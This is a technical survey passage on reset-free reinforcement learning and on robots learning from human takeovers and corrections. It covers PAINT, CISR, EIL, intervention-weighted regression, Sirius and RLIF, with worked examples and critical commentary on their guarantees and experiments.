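Bisection is a quick way to label every state in an attempt as recoverable or not. For an attempt of 1,000 steps, the person first judges the state at step 500. If it is recoverable, they judge step 750 next, and if not, step 250. About ten judgments are enough to label all 1,000 states, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An attempt of 25,000 steps needs about 15.

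PAINT uses the labels to change the critic as well. Whenever an action leads to an irrecoverable state, the critic's target becomes

Q(s, a) = (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is a small positive number. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the target is −10. This is what the robot would get if it lost 0.1 at every step forever. For tasks without randomness, Xie and colleagues prove that any action leading to a recoverable state then has a higher Q-value than any action leading to an irrecoverable one, under every policy.

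This preference is so strict that our robot would stand on its mark forever rather than go through the locking door, however large the reward in the hallway, because the critic replaces that reward with the penalty. Xie and colleagues rule out this conflict by assuming that the best policy visits only recoverable states.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on two simulated object-handling tasks. In the tabletop task, the robot moved a mug to one of four positions and could not retrieve it if it crossed a boundary. In the other, the robot inserted a peg into a box on a narrow table and could drop the peg off the edge. PAINT needed 80 resets in the tabletop task and 124 in the peg task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. They summarise this as around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms required. Requests for resets became rarer as training went on.

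The comparison with Leave No Trace, one of those earlier algorithms, somewhat favours PAINT. In these tests, Leave No Trace requested a reset after one failed 300-step attempt to return, although Eysenbach and colleagues had found that allowing more attempts saves many resets. It also received no labels, whereas PAINT used 1,021 in the tabletop task and 2,083 in the peg task. At ten seconds per label, the tabletop task would take a person nearly three hours to label. The tabletop robot also started with 1,000 randomly generated examples of irrecoverable states.

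A low number of resets doesn't by itself show that a method works. MEDAL, an algorithm that learns to return to states seen in demonstrations, had no rule for requesting help. It used only ten resets and made no meaningful progress. PAINT needed many more resets in a harder task, where a simulated cheetah could flip onto its back. It took about 750 resets to reach its final performance, roughly as many as a method that received a label at every step indicating whether the cheetah had flipped. But PAINT used only 8,748 labels on average, compared with 3 million for that method.

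The classifier did not always learn to identify recoverable states. In a maze with trenches the robot could not escape, the trained classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as recoverable but marked everything else as irrecoverable, including floor from which the robot could have returned. Xie and colleagues consider this useful because it leaves the robot less to explore. In effect, though, the classifier had learned something closer to a support set, and it would have triggered a request for human help when the robot was merely off its route.

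Their theory does not cover such a classifier. If R̂ is wrong by at most δ in every state, the learned policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most

2δ (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε close to 0, the bound is 20,000δ. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.005. In the maze, δ must have been close to 1 on much of the floor, yet the robot learned the task. The bound allows for errors in any state, but in practice few errors do much harm unless they are along a good route.

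Wrong answers from the person are a bigger problem, because bisection extends each answer to many states. Suppose the robot gets stuck at step 300 of 1,000 and the person mistakenly judges the state at step 500 to be recoverable. The search then looks only at later steps, and at least 200 irrecoverable states are labelled recoverable. Xie and colleagues simulated this kind of error in the maze by making 20% of the answers about trenches wrong. To limit the effect, they asked about ten neighbouring states and took the majority answer, and the robot succeeded 60% of the time. When the errors instead labelled floor next to the trenches as irrecoverable, it succeeded 80% of the time. No people gave labels in these experiments.

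The robot may need fewer labels if it asks only about states for which the classifier is unsure. In the maze, this reduced the number of labels from about 3,000 to fewer than 100, with similar success. Another weakness is harder to fix: the classifier may mistake irrecoverable states for recoverable ones if the robot first meets them late in training. The robot will then stay stuck for a long time before requesting help.

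### Where to put the robot back

The resets described so far always return the robot to a starting state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces CISR, in which an automatic teacher rescues a learning program, the student. The paper compares this to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle, who catches the child and lets the ride continue from there rather than from the start. CISR's teacher doesn't have to know how to do the task.

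The teacher has a small collection of rescue rules. Each rule i has a set of trigger states D_i and a reset distribution T_i(s′ | s), which gives the probability of moving the student from trigger state s to state s′. The task works normally unless the student is in D_i, where the rule overrides its action, moves the student to a safe state and gives no reward. The attempt then continues, whereas a support set would have ended it.

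A student could learn to exploit this. If someone always carried our robot from the staircase to a spot near the door, heading for the stairs would be a good strategy. Turchetta and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of rescues per attempt to τ_i, and the expected number of failures that happen despite the teacher to κ_i. They prove that if

τ_i + κ_i ≤ κ

then a policy that respects both limits will fail at most κ times per attempt, on average, once the teacher has gone. Without the teacher, the student can fail only in places where it used to need rescue or in places where the teacher could not help anyway. If people will accept 0.05 failures per attempt, the limits could be 0.04 rescues and 0.01 failures.

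A second result is that the student never fails during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single step leads from outside the trigger set to an unsafe state. For a robot that moves at most 20 cm per step, a trigger strip more than 20 cm deep along the top of the stairs would be enough. Placing that strip requires knowing where the stairs are, however. CISR takes the trigger sets as given and learns only which rule to apply at each stage of training.

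Turchetta and colleagues tried three reset rules on a slippery version of Frozen Lake with many obstacles. Two returned the student to its position one step earlier, one when it was one square from the water and the other when it was two squares away. The third was triggered in the same states as the one-square rule but sent the student back to the start. Students trained only under the third rule did not explore enough to reach the goal. Those trained only under a step-back rule found the goal but stopped improving, because they had learned to rely on resets that would not be available later.

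To find a better sequence, the teacher tried different curricula on 30 students in turn. It settled on using a step-back rule first, then the rule that returned students to the start. Students trained this way did better than those trained under any single rule or without a teacher. The two rules at one square's distance triggered in the same states, so the difference between their students came from where each rule put the student and how many rescues it allowed.

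The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground it can't sense. The rules triggered an intervention when the craft left a narrow or a wide funnel above the pad, or came down too fast or too tilted. Each row of the table shows averages over ten students.

| Training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures afterwards | Failures during training |
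|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The best curriculum lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points and avoided nearly all the crashes during training. The few remaining crashes show that the rules did not quite meet the conditions for complete safety. The trained students still failed in about one landing in ten, so safety during training did not ensure safe landings afterward. The same curriculum also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network. This matters because training 30 physical robots to find a good curriculum would be impractical. Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding one in simulation and then applying it to real machines.

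### Counting resets as a cost

These methods reduce resets in experiments but don't guarantee how many a robot will need. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, give what they believe is the first algorithm with such a guarantee. Each attempt lasts H steps and starts where the previous one ended, unless the robot has entered a state in which a person would normally intervene. In that case, the person resets the robot, and it receives no more reward in that attempt. The robot isn't told in advance which states these are.

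Over K attempts, the researchers keep two accounts. One is regret, as with support sets, except that the comparison is now with the best policy that never needs a reset. The other is

Resets(K) = Σ Pr(attempt k needs a reset), summed over k = 1, …, K

They turn the problem into a game between two learning procedures. One chooses the policy π, and the other sets a price λ(s) for a reset in an attempt that starts from s. In attempt k, which starts from sₖ, they compete over

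L(π, λ) = V_r(sₖ) − λ(sₖ) · V_c(sₖ)

where V_r is the expected reward of the attempt and V_c the probability of a reset. The policy player tries to make L large and the price player tries to make it small. Suppose a short cut past the stairs earns 30 units with a 10% risk of a reset, and a detour earns 28 with no risk. At a price of 10, the short cut is worth 29 and the policy player prefers it. At a price of 25 it is worth only 27.5, and the detour wins.

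Nguyen and Cheng prove that the regret and the number of resets are each at most the sum of the two players' regrets in this game. If both players use procedures whose regret grows more slowly than K, resets per attempt fall towards zero. Designers can therefore use the large existing theory of such games.

The robot starts each attempt from a different point. If a task allows a few violations, the best way to use them depends on where the robot starts, so there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point. This problem disappears if no resets are allowed. The robot can then rule out every action that adds to the risk of a reset and choose the most rewarding of the rest. This policy is best from every starting point where a reset is avoidable.

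The guarantee assumes that some policy can avoid a reset from every state in which an attempt begins, so the person must put the robot down in states that allow this. If the person keeps choosing states where a reset is unavoidable, the number of resets will grow in proportion to K however well the robot learns.

The bound grows with √K, where K is the number of attempts, so four times as many attempts at most double it. For a task with finitely many states |S| and actions |A|, and H steps per attempt, it is roughly √(|S|³|A|³H⁴K), leaving out constants and logarithms. With 64 states, four actions and 50 steps per attempt, that is about 10 million times √K. Since each attempt can have at most one reset, the bound is useful only beyond about 100 trillion attempts. It shows that learning to avoid resets is possible in principle, but doesn't estimate how often a real robot will need one.

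Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, questions whether returning to the same state is the right test. Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible, but nobody minds if the result is at least as good. He therefore looks at g\*(s), the highest average reward per step that a robot can earn in the long run from state s. A whole decision process is recoverable, by his definition, if

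max g\*(s) − min g\*(s) = 0

taken over all states. An irrecoverable action, on this view, is one after which the robot can no longer earn the same rewards.

The locking door shows the difference. If the robot earns its reward by staying in the hallway, it loses nothing by going through, and Dai's test does not flag the door. If it earns its reward by fetching things from the room, the door is a trap. The test depends on the reward function, so it misses a broken vase if the rewards don't account for the vase. A long-run average also leaves out any loss that happens only once.

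Dai then adds an action called RESET, which is available in every state, earns no reward, and always returns the robot to its initial state. He calls this a reset-equipped decision process. Unlike in Nguyen and Cheng's model, the robot must decide for itself when it is trapped. Dai concentrates on tasks in which resets don't raise the best achievable average reward from the initial state, so a fully trained robot doesn't need them. He therefore counts each reset during training as a second kind of regret.

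Dai's algorithm, Reset-UCRL, adapts a standard method that explores by assuming the best about anything it is uncertain of. The standard method would try RESET in many places to learn what it does, so Dai gives the algorithm this information in advance. In a small simulated example, Reset-UCRL earned more reward and reset less often than two versions of the standard method, and it never reset while in the most rewarding part of the environment. Dai describes these results as preliminary.

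### Resets for pre-trained robots

Recent work often starts with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pre-trained network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *CRONOS* (2026) is a benchmark for training such robots further without resetting after every attempt. It distinguishes scene resets, which put the objects back, from arm resets, which the robot can do automatically. Training became less efficient as scene resets became rarer, but resetting only the arm recovered some of the loss. It raised one VLA model's success rate by 25 percentage points, and by 10 points when scene resets were one-eighth as frequent.

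The arm was not stuck in these cases. According to *CRONOS*, the pre-trained model had adapted to certain initial poses and did worse as the arm drifted away from them. Like the ball and cup, this shows that a reset can help a robot that is in no danger. It also suggests that people could save effort by restoring only the part of the scene that matters.

Another way to save effort is to have software write the reset routine. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents do this by combining existing tools for recognising objects, grasping them and planning motions. For a task where the robot inserts a graphics card into a motherboard, the routine finds the slot, pulls the card out while checking the grip, and carries it to a parking position. It also detects failures and retries. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses a system built on vision-language models to run the practice loop, whereas earlier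 methods relied on learned reset policies or on tasks that undo one another.

Neither approach makes every state recoverable. A routine that can pull a card from its slot may be useless once the card is on the floor. According to Xie and colleagues, most earlier work on learning without resets assumed that the robot could undo everything. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a scale of reversibility for measuring where such learning fails, and *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) addresses the physical toll of practising without resets. In navigation, our robot could often back away after bumping into a chair. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) reconsiders the usual practice of resetting navigation robots straight after a collision.

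## Good-enough states: what it means when the person does nothing

For most of a training session, the person watches the robot and does nothing. HG-DAgger discards these stretches and trains only on corrections. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treat the person's inaction as approval. Their algorithm labels what the robot did while the person left it alone as good enough, and what it did just before a takeover as bad.

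Avoiding interruption is a more modest aim than copying the expert. Spencer and colleagues argue that a robot with this aim can learn from much less than one that has to act as well as possible everywhere, which needs the expert's answer in every state. It needs to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but it doesn't have to rank the acceptable behaviours.

### The good-enough region

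EIL rests on three premises about the person:

1. The person regards some set G of state-action pairs, the good-enough region, as acceptable.
2. While the robot stays in G, the person does not intervene, even if they would have chosen a different action.
3. As soon as the robot leaves G, the person takes over and brings it back.

Kelly and colleagues' permitted set contains states, whereas G contains pairs of states and actions. When the robot is a metre from the table, G may include turning away but not driving on at full speed. G can also extend beyond the support set, because it includes driving through the gap between the table and the sofa if the person lets the robot do so.

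The third premise, that the person always takes over at the boundary, is the most demanding. When it holds, everything before the takeover was acceptable to them, but if they react late, the robot's last few moves before they noticed the problem also look like approved behaviour. A reviewer of the conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues predicted that this premise would probably fail with real people, who are inconsistent and whose standards shift as the robot improves. Later researchers tested the premises on recordings of real users. A fixed region also can't represent a person who loses patience with a robot that pauses in the recess, because the person's judgement changes while the state and the action stay the same.

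Given the premises, the robot should minimise

(average time outside G) + λ · (share of the person's corrections that the policy gets wrong)

where both terms refer to situations that the robot's own policy leads to, and λ sets their relative weight. To separate the robot's driving from the person's, Spencer and colleagues treat a takeover as the end of the robot's attempt, just as an emergency stop would be. They store the person's driving separately.

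### Turning an attempt into constraints

Suppose the robot drives for 60 steps, after which the person takes over and steers for 12. EIL sorts these steps into three groups:

- The robot's first 45 pairs are good enough.
- Its last 15 pairs are bad. The designer can also mark the first few of the person's pairs as bad, because the robot is still in a bad place when the person takes hold of the joystick.
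- All 12 of the person's pairs are corrections to imitate.

If the person never steps in, all 60 of the robot's pairs count as good enough.

The figure of 15 comes from the length of the car's plans in the experiments. At each step, the car compared 64 short manoeuvres, each lasting 15 steps and covering about 3 metres. It carried out the first step of the best one, then compared again. By the time the car reached a bad position, it had usually been planning to go there for about 15 steps. That was longer than the person's reaction time, so Spencer and colleagues based the figure on the plan length.

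EIL then learns a function Q_θ(s, a), where θ stands for its adjustable weights. **This Q is a cost, so low values are good, which is the opposite of the usual convention for Q-values.** The robot always takes the action with the lowest cost. With a threshold B, the three groups of pairs become three kinds of constraint:

Good enough: Q_θ(s, a) ≤ B

Bad: Q_θ(s, a) > B

Correction: Q_θ(s, a) < Q_θ(s, a′) for every other action a′

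Counting broken constraints would give the learner little guidance, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Spencer and colleagues therefore use hinge losses, which are zero when a constraint holds and otherwise grow with the size of the violation:

ℓ_good = max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − B)

ℓ_bad = max(0, B − Q_θ(s, a))

ℓ_correction = Σ max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − Q_θ(s, a′)), summed over the other actions a′

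The choice of B makes no real difference, since adding a constant to every cost has the same effect as moving the threshold. The experiments used B = 0. Here is how the losses might look for our robot partway through training, if it can go left, straight on or right:

| Situation and action | Label | Current Q | Requirement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, straight on | Good enough | 0.4 | At most 0 | 0.4 |
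| Open floor, left | Good enough | −0.7 | At most 0 | 0 |
| Near the table, straight on | Bad | −0.3 | Above 0 | 0.3 |
| At the takeover, left | Correction | 0.2 | Below straight on (−0.1) and right (0.5) | 0.3 |

With λ = 1, the total is 1.0. Training will lower the cost of driving straight across open floor and raise the cost of driving straight near the table. At the takeover, left only needs a lower cost than the other two actions. Costs of 0.2 for left, 0.6 for straight on and 0.5 for right would satisfy the constraint, although all three are above the threshold. The function can therefore represent a position as bad and still rank one action there as the best.

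Under the published formulas, a function that gives every pair a cost of exactly 0 has zero loss, even though it can't distinguish a clear floor from a collision. The hinge loss only requires bad pairs to have a cost of at least 0, when the cost should be above 0. A margin, such as requiring bad pairs to have a cost of at least 1, would rule out this solution.

EIL's Q also lacks a critic's link between the values of successive states. When a critic learns that a state is bad, further training gradually lowers the values of the states that lead to it. In EIL, a takeover at step 60 causes step 50 to be labelled bad only because the designer chose to label the 15 steps before a takeover that way. If the robot's mistake came at step 40, EIL labels it good enough. Spencer and colleagues write that a poor choice of the number of steps makes performance decline gradually towards that of HG-DAgger,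 but they don't present an experiment that varies it.

### What the guarantee covers

The robot's policy determines which states it visits, and so which data it gets. Spencer and colleagues deal with this as DAgger does, by refitting the weights after each round to everything collected so far. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the average loss of weights θ on the situations that arise in round i, and θᵢ for the weights the robot actually used in that round. Over N rounds,

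ε_N = the smallest value of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) for any single θ

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − ε_N

ε_N is the loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight, and γ_N is the average regret for not having used them from the start. By the theorem, at least one of the learned policies has an expected loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in the situations its own actions lead to. This is because ε_N + γ_N is by definition the average loss of all the policies, and the best policy can't be worse than the average. If five rounds gave losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be 0.4, and at least one policy would have a loss of 0.4 or less.

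The bound becomes useful because γ_N shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/N for losses with enough curvature. More rounds don't necessarily reduce ε_N, which stays large if the person is inconsistent or the robot's sensors miss what the person cares about, because no weights will then fit the labels. The guarantee applies to the hinge loss and doesn't directly limit the number of collisions or takeovers. It also requires the loss to be convex in the weights, so it doesn't cover neural networks, although the same training procedure works with them.

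The theorem holds for each part of the loss separately, which leads to two corollaries.

If the robot learns only from the good-enough and bad labels, the bound applies to staying inside G. An emergency stop button provides enough information for this, so the person never has to demonstrate anything, but the robot has to try alternatives to find out which are acceptable. As with a support set, the robot may also satisfy every constraint by waiting at its starting position, if the person tolerates that.

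If the robot learns only from corrections, as in HG-DAgger, the bound applies to how well it imitates recoveries. Such a robot may recover perfectly each time and still keep entering states that need correction. Spencer and colleagues construct an example in which a robot reaches a fork. If it goes left, it enters a state where the person always takes over and steers left again. If it goes right, nobody needs to intervene. The correction loss is 0 both for a policy that goes left twice, because it copies the person exactly, and for a policy that goes right, because it is never corrected. The loss for leaving G is 2 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so only this loss distinguishes them.

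In practice, HG-DAgger starts from demonstrations, and a demonstration that turned right at the fork would show the robot which way to go. The example shows that corrections alone may not be enough, but it doesn't show that HG-DAgger is bound to fail.

### Driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, first in simulation and then on the real machine. The cost function was a weighted sum of a constant and four measurements: whether a manoeuvre crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how far it stayed from obstacles and how far it strayed from a rough reference path. The car therefore had only five weights to learn, which helps to explain why a few hundred samples (single time steps) were enough. A person's steering rarely matched any of the 64 manoeuvres exactly, so the researchers replaced it with the manoeuvre whose path was closest.

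Every algorithm began with the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration. In each round, the car drove 10 to 15 metres through either a straight hallway or a sharp right turn.

In simulation, the expert was a program with hand-tuned weights. It took over whenever its own cost for the car's chosen action rose above a threshold B_E and handed back control once the cost fell below it, so the three premises held by construction. EIL reached a given level of performance with fewer expert samples and fewer total samples than behaviour cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. Since HG-DAgger amounts to EIL without the good-enough and bad labels, EIL's advantage over it must come largely from those labels.

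The researchers also varied how strict the programmed expert was, comparing five values of B_E from −1 to 1 after 200 time steps. An intermediate value worked best. A strict expert took over so early that the car saw few different situations, and the expert had to supply more samples. At the strict extreme, the expert always drives and the method becomes behaviour cloning. A lenient expert hardly ever took over, so the car received neither disapproval nor corrections. Spencer and colleagues advise supervisors to be patient if they can, though a real person can't set their own threshold so precisely.

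On the real car, a person supervised the right turn and was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on likely collisions and jerky steering. The first two columns of figures give the number of samples needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The other two describe the policies after 24 rounds of up to 70 steps.

| Driver | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
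|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Person | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

EIL steered much more smoothly than HG-DAgger and almost as smoothly as the person. The researchers attribute this partly to EIL learning from the smooth driving that the person didn't correct. But smoothness alone isn't enough, since the cloned policy was the smoothest of all and never learned to avoid collisions.

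EIL needed less data in simulation, but in the table it used 88 more expert samples than HG-DAgger and twice as many samples in total. It also drove about 4 cm closer to obstacles, and both learned policies kept much less clearance than the person did. One reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper suggested that EIL took longer because it was also learning to drive straight, whereas HG-DAgger only had to learn to avoid the walls. Another thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had used half as many samples. In the published table, though, the sample counts show when collisions stopped, and the researchers compared smoothness after the same number of rounds. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one corner and a carefully instructed supervisor, with no measure of how much the results vary between runs.

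### When the expert is inconsistent

In their conference paper, Spencer and colleagues said they would run a user study to see what happens with less consistent experts. The journal version examined the question in a simulated racing game, using another program as the expert. This was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and it took over based on how it scored states. It often scored similar-looking states very differently, so EIL labelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad.

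EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues attribute the plateau to the erratic scores and suggest that a novice supervisor might have a similar effect. However, HG-DAgger doesn't use the good-enough and bad labels, so wrong labels can't be the whole reason. Erratic takeovers also affect which corrections a robot receives. The game doesn't test whether a robot might satisfy the person by standing still, because the car accelerated constantly and had no brakes.

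People can also be inconsistent without making a mistake. A reviewer pointed out that an expert may pass an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, so EIL would have to rate each side better than the other. But the hinge losses are all zero if EIL rates left and right equally and straight on worse, so the robot can take either route. It might still switch back and forth between them as it approaches.

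*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* presents a method that estimates two kinds of uncertainty, one from the robot's lack of experience in a situation and the other from conflicts in the teacher's demonstrations. The robot uses these estimates to decide when to ask for help. The teacher can give corrections or ratings, or stay silent, which counts as approval. In experiments with highly ambiguous teachers, the robot learned faster with this method than with the others tested.

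### Weighting imitation by the timing of takeovers

EIL compares the person's action with every other possible action, so it needs a list of separate actions. No such list exists for a robot arm, which can move its gripper to any position and angle within reach. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the timing of takeovers to weight each action in ordinary imitation.

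Many robot arm tasks contain bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements will work, such as pushing a pod into the slot of a coffee machine. People tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so their corrections show both where the bottleneck is and how to pass it.

Their method, intervention-weighted regression, draws equal numbers of samples from the corrections and from the rest of the data and minimises

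E‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + E‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

where I marks corrections, R marks everything else, and each term is an average squared error. If the robot has recorded 9,000 other steps and 1,000 steps of correction, each step of correction counts nine times as much as each of the others.

It may seem pointless to train the robot on actions it already takes. Mandlekar and colleagues include them to keep the new policy close to the old one. A policy trained without them may change its behaviour in parts of the task that used to go well, and then fail in places where nobody has corrected it. They derive this from a model of the person as someone who chooses a distribution q over attempts to maximise

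E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π)

Here R(τ) is the reward of attempt τ, p_π is the distribution of attempts the robot would produce alone, and KL measures how far q departs from p_π. A person who takes over only where necessary raises the reward while changing little else. The robot then fits its policy to the resulting attempts, and the cycle repeats. Under this model, the person's inaction is informative because it leaves the robot's own behaviour in the data.

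The researchers tested the method on two tasks with a simulated arm, which operators controlled remotely by moving a smartphone. The operators first gave 30 demonstrations, then supervised three rounds of training. The percentages are final success rates. All the methods below the first row received about the same amount of additional human control.

| Training | Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Loading a coffee machine (three operators) |
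|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All data, without balancing | 74.7% | – |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version of each policy saved during training, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the figures themselves. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied the balanced weighting to the data collected with HG-DAgger, success rose from 75.3% to 87.3% in the threading task and from 69.6% to 85.6% in the coffee task. The improvement therefore came mainly from how the method used the data. Balancing did not always help this much. On the threading data collected with the balanced method, success was 86.0% without balancing and 87.3% with it.

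Squared error is a worse choice than EIL's hinge losses when the expert sometimes goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, because the average of the two actions may lead straight into it. Intervention-weighted regression also copies the robot's actions from just before a takeover, which are the most likely to have been mistakes.

### Discounting the moments before a takeover

Sirius, a system for training robot arms while they work, addresses this last problem. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the data into demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and the robot's actions just before a takeover. They give each class c the weight

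w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is its actual share of the data and P\*(c) the share they want it to have. Corrections get a target share of one half and the moments before a takeover get zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions make up the remainder. The policy then maximises the weighted log-probability of the recorded actions, E[w(c) · log π(a | s)]. For a data set with the following shares, the weights would be:

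| Class | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Ordinary robot actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Robot actions just before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |

In Sirius, "just before" means the last 15 actions, which take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. A slower operator or a faster robot would need a different number. EIL's car also used 15 actions, but for a different reason.

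A weight of zero is milder than EIL's "bad" label, because the policy stops copying those actions but isn't trained to avoid them. The person's approval also counts for less than in EIL, since an ordinary robot action in this example has only a tenth of the weight of a correction.

Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with intervention-weighted regression and other methods on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report that Sirius's success rate was 8% higher than that of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm. The simulated tests used three random seeds. On the real arm, each method had one training run and 32 test trials, so each success rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points from chance alone. One operator supervised each task, and the researchers acknowledge that this person's skill and risk tolerance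 may have affected the results.

Removing the special treatment of any one class made the policy worse in the simulated tasks. Performance was best when corrections had a target share of one half. Liu and colleagues think a smaller share wastes the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data. They also tried an algorithm that learns values from rewards based on the same classes, but it performed poorly, perhaps because the operator had made sure every recorded attempt eventually succeeded.

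The operator had to intervene less each round, and the decrease was larger than with intervention-weighted regression, but someone still had to watch the robot all the time. Sirius trains each new policy while the previous one controls the robot, so corrections take effect only in a later round. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) introduced PVP4Real, which trains mobile robots in real time from interventions and demonstrations, without rewards or pretraining.

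As a robot improves, attempts without any intervention make up more and more of its data. Liu and colleagues tested which attempts to discard when the robot's memory was limited to 500. One simulated task had produced more than 3,000 attempts and the other more than 1,600. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions first worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training took about half as long. None of the other four strategies matched this, including discarding the oldest attempts or those with the most interventions. The remaining attempts contained the most corrections and probably the widest range of situations, whereas another uneventful attempt adds little once a person has let the robot do the same thing hundreds of times.

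## Avoiding interventions as a goal, and why it can fail

EIL assigns blame to a fixed number of steps before each takeover, and its designer has to choose that number. If every intervention counts as a penalty, a critic can learn how far back the blame should go. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, builds a training method on this idea. Ainsworth and colleagues assumed that the robot already had a reward for the task, but in RLIF the penalty is the only reward, so the robot learns only to give the person as few reasons as possible to step in.

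### The intervention as the only reward

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The robot acts. The person may take over at any step, drive for a few steps and hand control back, several times in one attempt if necessary.
2. If the person takes over at step t, the robot's transition from step t − 1 to step t gets a reward of −1.
3. Every other transition gets 0, including those the person produces.
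4. All the transitions go into the replay buffer, and an off-policy algorithm trains on them.

Luo and colleagues use RLPD, an existing actor-critic algorithm that combines earlier data with new experience. They leave the algorithm unchanged and put a few demonstrations in the buffer at the start.

Suppose our robot turns towards the table at step 40, and the person takes over at step 60. With a discount of 0.99, the robot's last action has a Q-value of −1, and the turn has a Q-value of −0.99¹⁹, or about −0.83. If turning the other way leads to no intervention, that action has a Q-value of 0. The critic can therefore learn a lower value for turning towards the table, which EIL would have labelled good enough because it happened more than 15 steps before the takeover.

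RLIF also relies less on the person's skill, on the argument that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying that braking would not teach the car to keep its distance. RLIF stores the braking in the replay buffer, so the critic can learn from what happens next, but it does not require the policy to imitate it.

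### What the timing has to convey

If the person's actions may be poor, the timing of interventions has to carry the information. Luo and colleagues model a person with two separate abilities. The policy π_exp describes how they would act. The reference value function Q_ref describes how they judge actions, and it belongs to a reference policy π_ref that may be much better than π_exp. The probability that they intervene in state s is

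β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

1 − β otherwise

where π is the robot's policy, δ is the person's tolerance and β is close to 1, for example 0.95. Suppose the person values turning away from the table at 0.9 and has a tolerance of 0.2. They will probably take over if the robot chooses an action they value at 0.6, and probably won't if they value it at 0.8.

With β = 0.95, the person also has a 5% chance of interrupting a good action. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one needless interruption is 92%. The noise affects every policy, so a good policy still gets fewer interruptions than a bad one.

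*MILE (2025)* instead models an operator who decides whether to intervene by predicting whether the robot is about to fail, without observing the action the robot takes in that state.

Under Luo and colleagues' model, a robot that doesn't move is still penalized, because the person values driving towards the door more highly and takes over. RLIF therefore needs a person who intervenes when the robot isn't making progress, as well as when it is in danger.

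### What the guarantee covers

Write V(π) for the value of policy π from the start of the task, V\* for the best possible value, and π̃ for a policy that minimises interventions. Luo and colleagues prove that

V\* − V(π̃) ≤ min( V\* − V(π_ref), V\* − V(π_exp) ) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the share of visited states in which the learned policy acts differently from the reference or from the expert, whichever share is larger. Suppose the best policy has a value of 90, the reference 85 and the expert 70. With δ = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10, so the learned policy is at most 15 below the best. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses only the expert's value and allows a gap of up to 30.

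Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but their proof doesn't quite show this. The bound they label DAgger still describes a policy that minimises interventions, in this case by a person who judges no better than they act, rather than a policy fitted to the expert's labels.

The proof also assumes a stricter person than the model above, one who compares the robot's action with the reference policy's action as well as the expert's. Under this assumption, the learned policy's value is within δε/(1 − γ) of both the reference policy's and the expert's, so the reference and expert values can differ by at most twice that amount, or 20 in the example. People who judge the robot's actions far better than they can control it should benefit most from RLIF, but for them the guarantee either doesn't apply or is very loose.

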